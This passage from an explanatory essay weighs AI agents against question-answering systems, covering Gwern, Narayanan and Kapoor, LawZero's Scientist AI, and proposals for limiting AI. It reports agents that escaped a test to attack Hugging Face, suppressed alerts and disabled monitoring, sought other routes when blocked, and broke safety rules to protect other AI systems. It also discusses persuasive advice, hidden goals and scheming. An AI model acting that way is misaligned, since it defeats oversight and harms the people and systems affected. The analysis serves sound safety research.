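California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also holds OpenAI responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On November 16 he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also cites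 OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The METR figures partly support OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but they do little to help its defence, because a company can be expected to prepare for a danger the whole industry knows about.

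None of this settles whether agents are more dangerous than systems that only answer, because who is responsible for a system and whether anyone can predict it are separate questions. The law in many places is strict about tigers because nobody can predict them. A keeper is responsible for what a tiger does even if it escapes, but the tiger is still dangerous to approach.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI said of the Australian breach that its models had taken actions it did not intend. Both statements can be true. A company that gives skilled hacking agents impossible tasks behind weak barriers should expect some of them to get out. But hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds would organise themselves to study a check that did not exist, and even Cotra, an expert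 who knew the outcome, guessed the motive wrong. An owner can prepare for the general danger with stronger barriers and closer monitoring, but cannot write a rule against every plan the agents might form.

When websites blocked the agent in Australia, it looked for another way to reach the same goal. Margaryan could answer that a defective machine is still a machine, since nobody calls brakes agents when they fail without their owner's consent. But brakes that fail don't try other ways to reach a goal, and engineers have to plan for that difference whatever they call the system. They can do so without believing that it has intentions in Margaryan's sense.

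Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties are involved. In the July case, one company trained the models, set the tasks and ran the computers. In the Replit case, Lemkin gave the instructions, Replit supplied the harness and the permissions, and the developer of the underlying model had shaped how it responded to both. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this problem will probably be worst where many agents interact, because investigators may not be able to tell when and how the failure began.

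## Why systems that answer get turned into systems that act

OpenAI and Replit chose to build agents. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ by one line of code. He thought tools should be "our default picture" of how advanced AI would work. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He expected people to turn tools into agents even if tools were safer, because agents make more money and learn more.

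### The person becomes the slowest step

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose human review takes a share $h$ of the total time, and the AI's part becomes $s$ times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}}.$$

If review takes half of a job's time, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the job's speed. If review takes a tenth, the limit is a tenfold speedup.

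| Share of time spent on review | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| A hundredth | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If review took a fraction $h$ of the original time and the AI is now $s$ times faster, removing the review makes the job faster by a further factor of $1+hs/(1-h)$. If review took half the original time, that factor is 2 with the original AI, 11 with one ten times faster, and 101 with one a hundred times faster. The owner therefore has more reason to drop the reviewer as the AI gets faster, even if the reviewer is as useful as ever.

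Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for people loses to one that doesn't. He therefore finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising.

People who review a system's choices can stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but players later mostly picked from its suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. But chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because the program has all the relevant information about the position, while an AI agent booking a trip may lack details such as the traveller's luggage.

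Amdahl's law also describes a single job from start to finish, and many jobs aren't urgent. A traveller who books a June flight in January loses nothing if the approval waits until evening. A company can run hundreds of jobs at once while reviewers work through a queue, although it has to pay for enough reviewers. It can also require fewer approvals. If approvals take half the time and the company keeps only the most important tenth of them, the upper limit on the speedup rises from twofold to twentyfold.

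Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument is that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a fault appeared in one of 1,000 successive versions of a program and has been in every version since. A programmer who has to choose all the tests in advance must test nearly every version to be sure of finding where the fault began. A programmer who chooses each test after seeing the last result can test the middle version, rule out half the candidates, and repeat. This takes about 10 tests, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

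He finds similar gains throughout machine learning. A model can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never come up in human games. A robot arm trained only on recordings of random movements might never learn to grip anything, because almost none of those movements would end in a grip.

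There is good evidence that letting a system make choices helps, but many of these choices have no effect outside a computer. AlphaGo's practice games affected nobody. OpenAI's mathematical agent could compute for hours on an open problem and then give people a paper to read. Gwern shows that a good adviser needs freedom to search and compute, which is much less than the freedom to send email or spend money. When a question requires an experiment in the outside world, a tool can propose it and a person can run it, though waiting for the person slows the work, as Amdahl's law describes. This separation depends on the sandbox being secure, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be working inside one.

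A system can also affect the world by influencing its users. YouTube once chose recommendations by predicting which video a person would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for how a recommendation affects what people do later. Gwern quotes an engineer who called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

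Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, is one. Google probably runs constant experiments on its users, and the routes it recommends change the traffic it then measures. Gwern calls it a "secret agent". Used this broadly, "agent" would cover almost any product a company improves by watching its customers, but the example does show a weakness in the idea of a tool. If millions of drivers follow directions without thinking, they are hardly a check on the system's effects.

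### The proof that an agent can match a tool

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer, so it can do anything a tool can do. Let $T$ be the set of ways a tool can behave and $A$ the larger set of ways an agent can behave. For any measure of performance $V$,

$$\max_{a\in A}V(a)\;\ge\;\max_{t\in T}V(t),$$

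because the best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it.

Gwern makes two assumptions about training: that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and that, where action does help, the agent looks far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. Both can fail, especially when mistakes are rare and serious.

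The inequality applies to the best possible systems, but an owner has to choose among the systems developers have actually trained. Suppose an agent that books without asking saves a traveller five francs' worth of time per trip, but one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and costs 10,000 francs. On average, the agent saves five francs per trip and loses 10. A tool would be better if the traveller reliably caught the bad bookings before paying. An agent that asked first could match the tool, but this one books without asking.

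The proof also holds only if $V$ measures what the owner wants. If $V$ is a flawed score, a larger set of possible actions contains more ways to exploit the flaw, so the agent that scores best may serve its owner worse than the tool would. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because an agent with access to an inbox has to resist every attempt. A cautious owner may prefer a system that can't send email to one that can but usually refrains.

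### From chatbots to agents, 2020 to 2026

For several years, Karnofsky's view seemed right. Language models could write essays, translate and program, but they pursued no goals between questions. In a 2023 discussion of the post *AGI isn’t just a technology*, one commenter said these models showed "a very surprising lack of agency" that alignment theorists had not predicted. Another replied that people had begun turning them into agents almost at once. In June 2020, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's model, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run on its own. Google's LaMDA gained access to the live internet soon afterwards, and startups such as Adept set out to build agents from language models. By 2023, OpenAI had connected its chatbot to hundreds of plugins that let it use outside software.

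AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop, worked badly, which persuaded some people that language models would make poor agents. Developers then began training models to complete multi-step tasks, rather than only running a chatbot in a loop. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

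In March 2025, a commentary in The Japan Times said the biggest unanswered question was whether the industry wanted to build AI agents that advise or agents that "take the wheel". By the autumn of 2026, two of the largest companies were offering the second kind to the public. Meta released Muse on September 8, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". OpenAI announced its Dots agents three weeks later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), they are always on, and each has its own computer in the cloud.

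*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. A quarter of them use it every day. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is more than $200. Meta's chief executive gave these figures to investors. Adoption has been fast, but only about 3% of the two countries' population have set up Muse, and fewer than 1% use it daily.

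Meta's plan to make money from Muse supports Gwern's economic argument. The company intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, so it has a financial reason to let the agent buy the shoes instead of only recommending them.

Computing costs were the main limit on Dots. OpenAI first offered them only to subscribers paying $100 a month, and its head of consumer products said wider access would require a breakthrough in efficiency. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini reports that one of the company's newer models does harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of the earlier model's cost.

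Gwern was right that companies would turn tools into agents. His claim about intelligence has held up less well, because models became very general mostly by predicting text that people had written. A defender of the claim could reply that people are agents, so a model that imitates their writing learns indirectly from their actions. That is plausible, but it also means that a system can get much of the benefit of acting without acting itself.

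### The case that firms will keep people in control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known opposing view. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They mainly distinguish between new methods, the products companies build with them, and the use of those products. Methods can improve quickly while use spreads slowly, because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

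For agents, they emphasise the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably. A mistake in booking travel is expensive enough that developers can't let an agent learn from millions of real attempts. In 2026 the two helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). If two agents each complete 90% of jobs, but one always fails on the same kind of job and the other fails at random, the owner can plan around the first much more easily. Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable but reliability is lagging* (2026) describes an agent that struggled at first to sort data in a spreadsheet, then built a sophisticated budget forecast with no apparent trouble.

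Narayanan and Kapoor also expect carelessness to be bad for business. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did best commercially, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that handing whole jobs to AI will be an "ever-present temptation", but think the risks will discourage companies from going too far and that regulation should reinforce this. Narayanan does not expect self-improving AI to be an exception. In remarks that O'Reilly quotes, he says safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions".

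Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Gwern about approvals. They think that requiring a person to approve every action usually leads that person to approve without checking, or else the system loses to "a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and narrow permissions, which can limit an agent without delaying each step. They and Gwern disagree mostly about whether companies will pay for these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that market forces probably failed with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although the pressure to remove people may be strongest there, because a drone that waits for approval can lose to one that doesn't.

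#### Where people use agents

The kinds of work people give to agents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. Much of it is programming, where people can test the results and undo most changes. Physicians in Utah are reducing their checks on AI prescriptions only in stages. United Airlines has banned outside agents from making bookings. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief expects adoption among businesses to be "uneven" because many are wary of losing their direct relationship with customers.

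The pace is harder to reconcile with decades of gradual change, at least in software. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Such a change is easiest at an AI company, so this doesn't show that hospitals or banks will follow soon. But experienced users elsewhere let coding agents approve their own actions more often than beginners do, which is the direction Gwern predicted. He gave no dates, so slow adoption wouldn't prove him wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

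The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They argue that the risks of AI come far more from using it than from developing it, but the agents involved were still being tested before release, when no customer could have rejected them for being unreliable. An agent that escapes from a test can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can do this too in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

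California sued OpenAI over the attack, so liability may yet discourage other companies. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and OpenAI had launched Dots in the meantime. The launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot. OpenAI evidently let those concerns affect which model it released, but it still sold agents.

### The November 2026 dispute

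In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They say that once the evidence shows an AI saves more lives than a human decision-maker, insisting on the human becomes irrational or even unethical.

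The report also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" but stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

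Amodei replied on the day the report appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such tasks. Axios stands by its report.

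In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The accusation is partly fair. A week later OpenAI made Dots available to many more people, and Meta plans to charge a fee on purchases Muse makes. But Anthropic also sells agents, so it has the same commercial reasons as OpenAI and Meta to automate more work, whatever their leaders say about the future of humanity.

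Amodei's distinction is clear for a flight booking and a parliament, but many decisions fall in between, such as which research to fund. People could also lose control without deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes Harari's fear that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A society could reach that point by automating one task at a time, each for a good reason.

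Amodei wants to limit the use of AI to build new AI, which his own company is pursuing. He says people should keep meaningful supervision over this work, because models could otherwise improve faster than people can control or adapt to them. A company racing its competitors also has the most to gain from removing the slowest step in this kind of work.

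## Whether AI can be confined to answering questions

If companies have strong reasons to turn advisers into agents, one response is to build very capable AI that remains an adviser. Karnofsky recommended this in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute Karnofsky had criticised, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that an AI that only proposes plans might be the best design. But he thought it sounded safe mainly because people described it in English, and that the dangers would appear once someone tried to write the program.

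### Advice that nobody can check

A person can veto a bad plan only if they recognise it as bad. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer. The user asks why, but nobody can verify the explanation. Similarly, a full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations.

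People can sometimes test advice they don't understand. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and try it on cells, and the proof checker Lean can check a proof however strange it looks. But the only real test of a plan to reform a country's pensions is to carry it out.

For plans like that, people depend on the AI's summary. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools versus agents* that writing good summaries is "nearly the entirety of the problem". An effective plan for a large goal might be to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician and run a long series of commands, and people would need to be told what these steps would lead to. Someone has to program the AI with a definition of a good summary. If the test is whether people later agree that the summary was good, the summary of a plan that alters people's minds until they agree will pass. Developers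 can practise on small problems where they already know the right summary, but this doesn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that nobody understands.

### Advice chosen for its effect on the reader

Yudkowsky borrowed a darker example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The AI produced only text, but it chose that text because of what the patient would do after reading it.

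Whether this can happen depends on what the program maximises. Let $V(a)$ be the predicted value of the outcome if someone carries out plan $a$. A ranking program reports the plan with the highest $V(a)$. A persuading program chooses the report $r$ that leads to the best expected outcome once the user has read it:

$$r^*=\arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}[V\mid \text{the user reads } r].$$

Suppose the programs have two plans to choose from:

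| Report | Value if adopted | Chance the user adopts it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described accurately | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Plan B, described accurately | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Plan A, described misleadingly | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The ranking program reports Plan A, which the user will probably reject, while the persuading program describes the plan misleadingly. Armstrong expected a tool to favour plans so seductive that nobody would want to stop them until it was too late. His prediction fits the persuading program. The ranking program might rank a horrifying plan first, but people could then reject it.

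Commenters on Armstrong's essay drew much the same distinction, but it is hard to maintain in practice. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which reward a reply for its effect on the person reading it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such training pushes models towards steering people instead of simply answering them.

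### Advice to give the AI more power

*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) points out that when an owner asks an AI for the best way to reach a goal, the AI itself may be a more useful resource than the owner's money, staff or time, so the best plan for many goals will be to turn it into an agent. A less obvious plan might have the owner consult it constantly and follow whatever it recommends. This argument applies even to the ranking program, which needs no desire for power to recommend such a plan, just as an honest consultant may sincerely believe that the client needs more consulting. Hiding the recommendation inside a harmless-looking plan would require a persuading program.

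One commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong had already answered a similar objection by arguing that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. Google Maps is safe in this respect because it can only suggest roads, whereas a general adviser can suggest anything its owner is able to do, including changing the adviser.

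### Predictions that bring about what they predict

Even a system that proposes no plans can affect the world through its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if a trusted AI puts the chance of failure at 20% or more. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct, because the first would keep depositors calm and the second would start the rush. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which forecast the AI should give.

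Giving the AI a goal makes this worse. If developers score it by the square of its error, the 5% forecast has an average penalty of about 0.05 and the 99% forecast about 0.01. A system that aims for long-run accuracy would therefore do better by ruining the bank, because a nearly certain collapse is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for question-answering systems that maximise long-term accuracy.

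| Danger in a system that only answers | Does it need a goal about the effects of its answers? |
|---|---|
| People can't check a plan they don't understand | No |
| The system words its advice to change what people do | Yes |
| A forecast brings about what it predicts | No, but a goal could make the system favour the worse forecast |
| The best plan gives the AI more power | No, unless the system hides it |

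Removing goals from the system would therefore deal with deception and leave much of the rest.

### How a short program turns an adviser into an agent

Tallinn's master program asked a predictor for the best next move and then made it. It works even if the predictor gives nothing except probabilities:

```
record = []
while not finished(goal, record):
    options = list_possible_actions(record)
    best = max(options, key=lambda a: probability(goal, record, a))
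    result = carry_out(best)
    record.append((best, result))
```

The program lists actions it could take next, such as searching another airport or paying for a ticket. It queries the predictor for the probability of reaching the goal after each one, takes the action with the highest probability, adds the result to its record, and repeats. With 50 options at each of 100 steps, the predictor receives 5,000 questions, and it may answer all of them honestly.

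The function called `probability` has no goal, no memory and no ability to act. The other lines supply all three, and a competent programmer could write them in an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users of their own system could turn it into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. A system can therefore have goals even if its predictor has none. At most, using such a predictor ensures that any goals come from people and are written in code that others can inspect.

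### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is pursuing a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio and his colleagues had published that February. The design aims for high intelligence, no goals and minimal affordances, the three factors of agency.

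#### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, expressed as causes and effects. It gives each theory $T$ a weight that depends on its length $L(T)$ in bits and on how well it predicts the data $D$:

$$P(T\mid D)\ \propto\ 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D\mid T).$$

If two theories fit equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The other part, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

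$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T).$$

Suppose a theory with 70% of the weight implies that a drug will harm 1% of patients, while a rival theory with 30% implies that it will harm 40%. The system reports a 12.7% chance of harm. A model that used only the more likely theory would report 1%, and a doctor relying on it would not know that a reasonable alternative predicted much more harm.

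No computer can go through every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Its developers would train it largely on artificial examples generated from the world model, much as AlphaGo learned from games it played against itself under the known rules of Go. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the network closer to a single correct answer, which would make the system safer as it grew. They contrast this with agents, whose schemes can improve with computing power. But the answer is correct only relative to the data and the starting assumptions, so more computing power will not reveal a hazard that the data contain little about.

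#### Separating claims from facts

A language model trained to continue human text learns to write what people would write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI's training data would instead label most text as something a particular source said at a particular time. If an airline said a ticket was refundable, for example, the data would record only that the airline said so. The system would have to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the ticket was refundable.

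This could also help against prompt injection. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the reader's emails, the system records that the page contained those words and has no reason to obey them. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, and their formal argument does not cover such attacks.

The long-term plan is to train the system from scratch instead of adapting a language model, because human text contains human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating those drives could explain misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. It might also help explain why some agents in July sacrificed their own runs for the group. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as safety checks, so some of the problem they want to avoid would remain.

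#### Training without consequences

An agent learns partly from the results of its actions, so training favours actions whose effects on the world were rewarded. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, and training would change only its internal parameters. Developers could add later events to a new version's data as ordinary observations. But they could not reward the system for good outcomes that its answers had led to, or keep one version over another for that reason.

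The last condition would be hard for a business to meet. A company that releases three versions and keeps the one whose answers customers liked best has selected that version for its effect on people, even if every training run followed the rules.

The system would also keep no memory between questions, so a hidden plan could not carry over from one answer to the next. But a system without memory can't notice that 5,000 questions, each harmless on its own, are steps in an agent's work. The software around it has to record the questions and supply that record when the system assesses a risk.

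#### Forecasts that affect the outcome

To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, the 2025 design has the system predict what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example if someone deleted it unread. For the bank, that forecast is 5%, and publishing it does no harm. If the bank were weaker and had a 25% chance of failing even with calm depositors, the system would forecast 25%. Publishing that forecast would cause a rush to withdraw money, which would make the forecast false.

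The 2026 paper handles this differently. It treats publishing a forecast $q$ as an action, written with the symbol "do", and looks for a forecast that remains true after publication:

$$q=P(\text{the bank fails}\mid \text{do}(\text{publish } q)).$$

For the stronger bank, both 5% and 99% satisfy the equation. Separate software chooses between them using a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the less harmful forecast. For the weaker bank, only 99% satisfies the equation, so the software compares the risk of publishing that forecast with the risk of withholding it, and withholds it.

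This answer is better because it accounts for the effects of forecasts. It also means that the software makes a choice about the world whenever several forecasts are consistent. The goal is now explicit, so people can argue about it.

### One proposed action, step by step

Scientist AI could also check other agents' actions before they happen. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch fixes a bug in a travel company's payment system but also copies card numbers into a log that all employees can read. The company forbids agents from exposing customers' data.

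The system assigns an 80% probability to the interpretation that the rule bars outsiders from getting the data, and 20% to the stricter interpretation that it also bars employees who don't need the data from seeing it.

**Risk.** It estimates a 0.5% chance that the patch breaks the rule on the first reading and a 60% chance on the stricter one. The average is

$$0.8\times0.5\%+0.2\times60\%=12.4\%.$$

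The company has set the software to allow actions with a risk below 1%, ask a person about those between 1% and 10%, and block the rest. The patch's risk is above 10%, so the software blocks it. A more cautious company could count an action as dangerous if any plausible reading forbids it, and the patch's risk would then be at least 60%.

**Comparison with doing nothing.** Leaving the bug in place also carries a risk, say a 2% chance of a data leak. The 2026 version of the software compares the odds of harm with and without the action, and this patch multiplies them by about seven. The agent then proposes a second patch, which hides the card numbers and has a risk of 0.3%. The software allows this patch because it is safer than doing nothing.

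The main weakness of the AI model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode was that it misjudged what the user had allowed. Considering several possible meanings of an instruction could help avoid this mistake, and Scientist AI should be good at that if it works as intended.

The comparison has two problems. It assumes that withholding an action is the cautious choice, which is wrong if thieves are already exploiting the bug. Small risks also add up over many approved actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest capping the total risk the system may take, but they leave the details to future work.

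### What LawZero has published

LawZero's main result so far is a theorem in the July 2026 paper. It concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the safety check in place. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by their error, which is how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

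The proof is short, and the argument depends mostly on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of making them all would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues also argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so nothing guides training towards the rare dangerous predictors.

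They call the chatbot figure only illustrative, and it should not reassure anyone, because a predictor's mistakes often share a cause. If a predictor wrongly treated constant flattery as harmless, it might approve all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 1,000 made this mistake, $R$ could be as high as 0.001. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be much less reassuring.

Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding several would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also does not cover honest mistakes from insufficient data, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It reports no experiments with a working Scientist AI and leaves testing its central assumptions to future work.

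LawZero now has the means to attempt such tests. In September 2026 The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) put its funding from the Canadian and German governments at CAN$300 million. In July the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. The design is supported by a detailed argument but has yet to be tested on a large neural network.

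### Two other ways to limit AI

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different approach in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through a large collection of services, each limited in task, budget and time. One service might translate a contract, another might check it for errors, and others might develop new services. Drexler doesn't rule out agents. A service could book a flight, for example, but it would stop once it had the ticket and would have no longer-term goals.

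Drexler also thought that people could prevent such systems from colluding by making them different from one another and controlling what they share. The agents in July were close to the opposite, since nearly all ran on the same model and all could reach the same server. The attack is therefore good evidence that Drexler's conditions matter, but only weak evidence against his proposal. Unlike in his picture, companies now use one very general model for a huge range of tasks, so the boundaries between services depend on the harness. A company could also connect many bounded services into something that behaves like a single agent with a long-term goal, and examining any one service would not reveal this.

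In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes allowing AI systems to have high levels of any two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not all three. A driverless car is autonomous and skilled but narrow, while a chatbot may be general and intelligent but acts only when asked. Aguirre wants governments to enforce this rule with limits on computing power and with strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine all three.

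| Proposal | What it restricts | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Goals and affordances | Broad knowledge and powerful reasoning | A short program can add what is missing |
| Drexler's services | Each system's task, budget and time | Agents for bounded jobs | Services may combine into a general agent |
| Aguirre's limit | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Any two of the three | Governments have to measure and enforce it |

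Aguirre's proposal is the only one of the three that directly addresses developers who don't want to cooperate, which also makes it the hardest to put into effect. Autonomy is especially difficult to regulate because it can change after a model is finished. A government could inspect a general, intelligent chatbot, and a customer could later turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Limits on computing power avoid that problem, but they also restrict systems that only answer questions.

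### Objections and replies

#### Lost usefulness

People want AI to do things like book their flights, which a system that only answers questions can't do. Yudkowsky observed that most software acts without asking. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and nobody would want to be asked.

Bengio and colleagues reply that many of the greatest benefits of AI would come from science, which needs understanding more than action. Scientist AI could propose the experiment that would best distinguish between competing theories. If two equally likely theories predict opposite results, one clean experiment settles the matter. People would then carry out the experiment, a step that is unnecessary in mathematics, as OpenAI's results showed.

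For everything else, Bengio and colleagues would let agents act and have Scientist AI check them. This recovers most of the usefulness, but safety then depends on the checker. They say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the best commercial models. They also accept that narrow agents, such as driverless cars, may be safe enough if their abilities are limited and their actions are checked.

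#### Goals that emerge in training

An AI system can have goals even if its developers didn't design it to have any. A network might learn to pursue a goal of its own while giving good answers in training, and nobody would notice until the goal had serious consequences.

The 2025 reply is that training disfavors hidden goals. A theory that includes instructions for a secret agent is longer and so gets much less weight, and the network would have to use some of its limited computing power for scheming instead of predicting. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a system that can predict people already needs detailed models of agents, and using one of them to supply a hidden goal might take few extra bits. And if the hidden agent answered every training question honestly, the data would not count against it.

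The 2026 paper also requires the system to explain itself. A generator proposes the intermediate steps of an argument in ordinary language, and what LawZero describes as a neutral estimator judges how likely each step is to be true. A false reassurance would then need a chain of false steps, which people could examine. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network may contain knowledge it can't put into words, and that their method doesn't fully solve the problem of extracting it.

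The strongest argument for confining AI to answering questions is a comparison with current practice. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the recent incidents as agents working towards goals that nobody had specified. OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the habits behind the July attack. Taking that reward away would remove one known cause of hidden goals, though they would still be possible.

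#### Misuse

An honest predictor would give honest answers to someone designing a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system assess each question and answer, and withhold anything too dangerous. This check protects a service that the developer runs, but someone who steals the model can delete the check, because it sits in the software outside the predictor. They can also add the agent loop.

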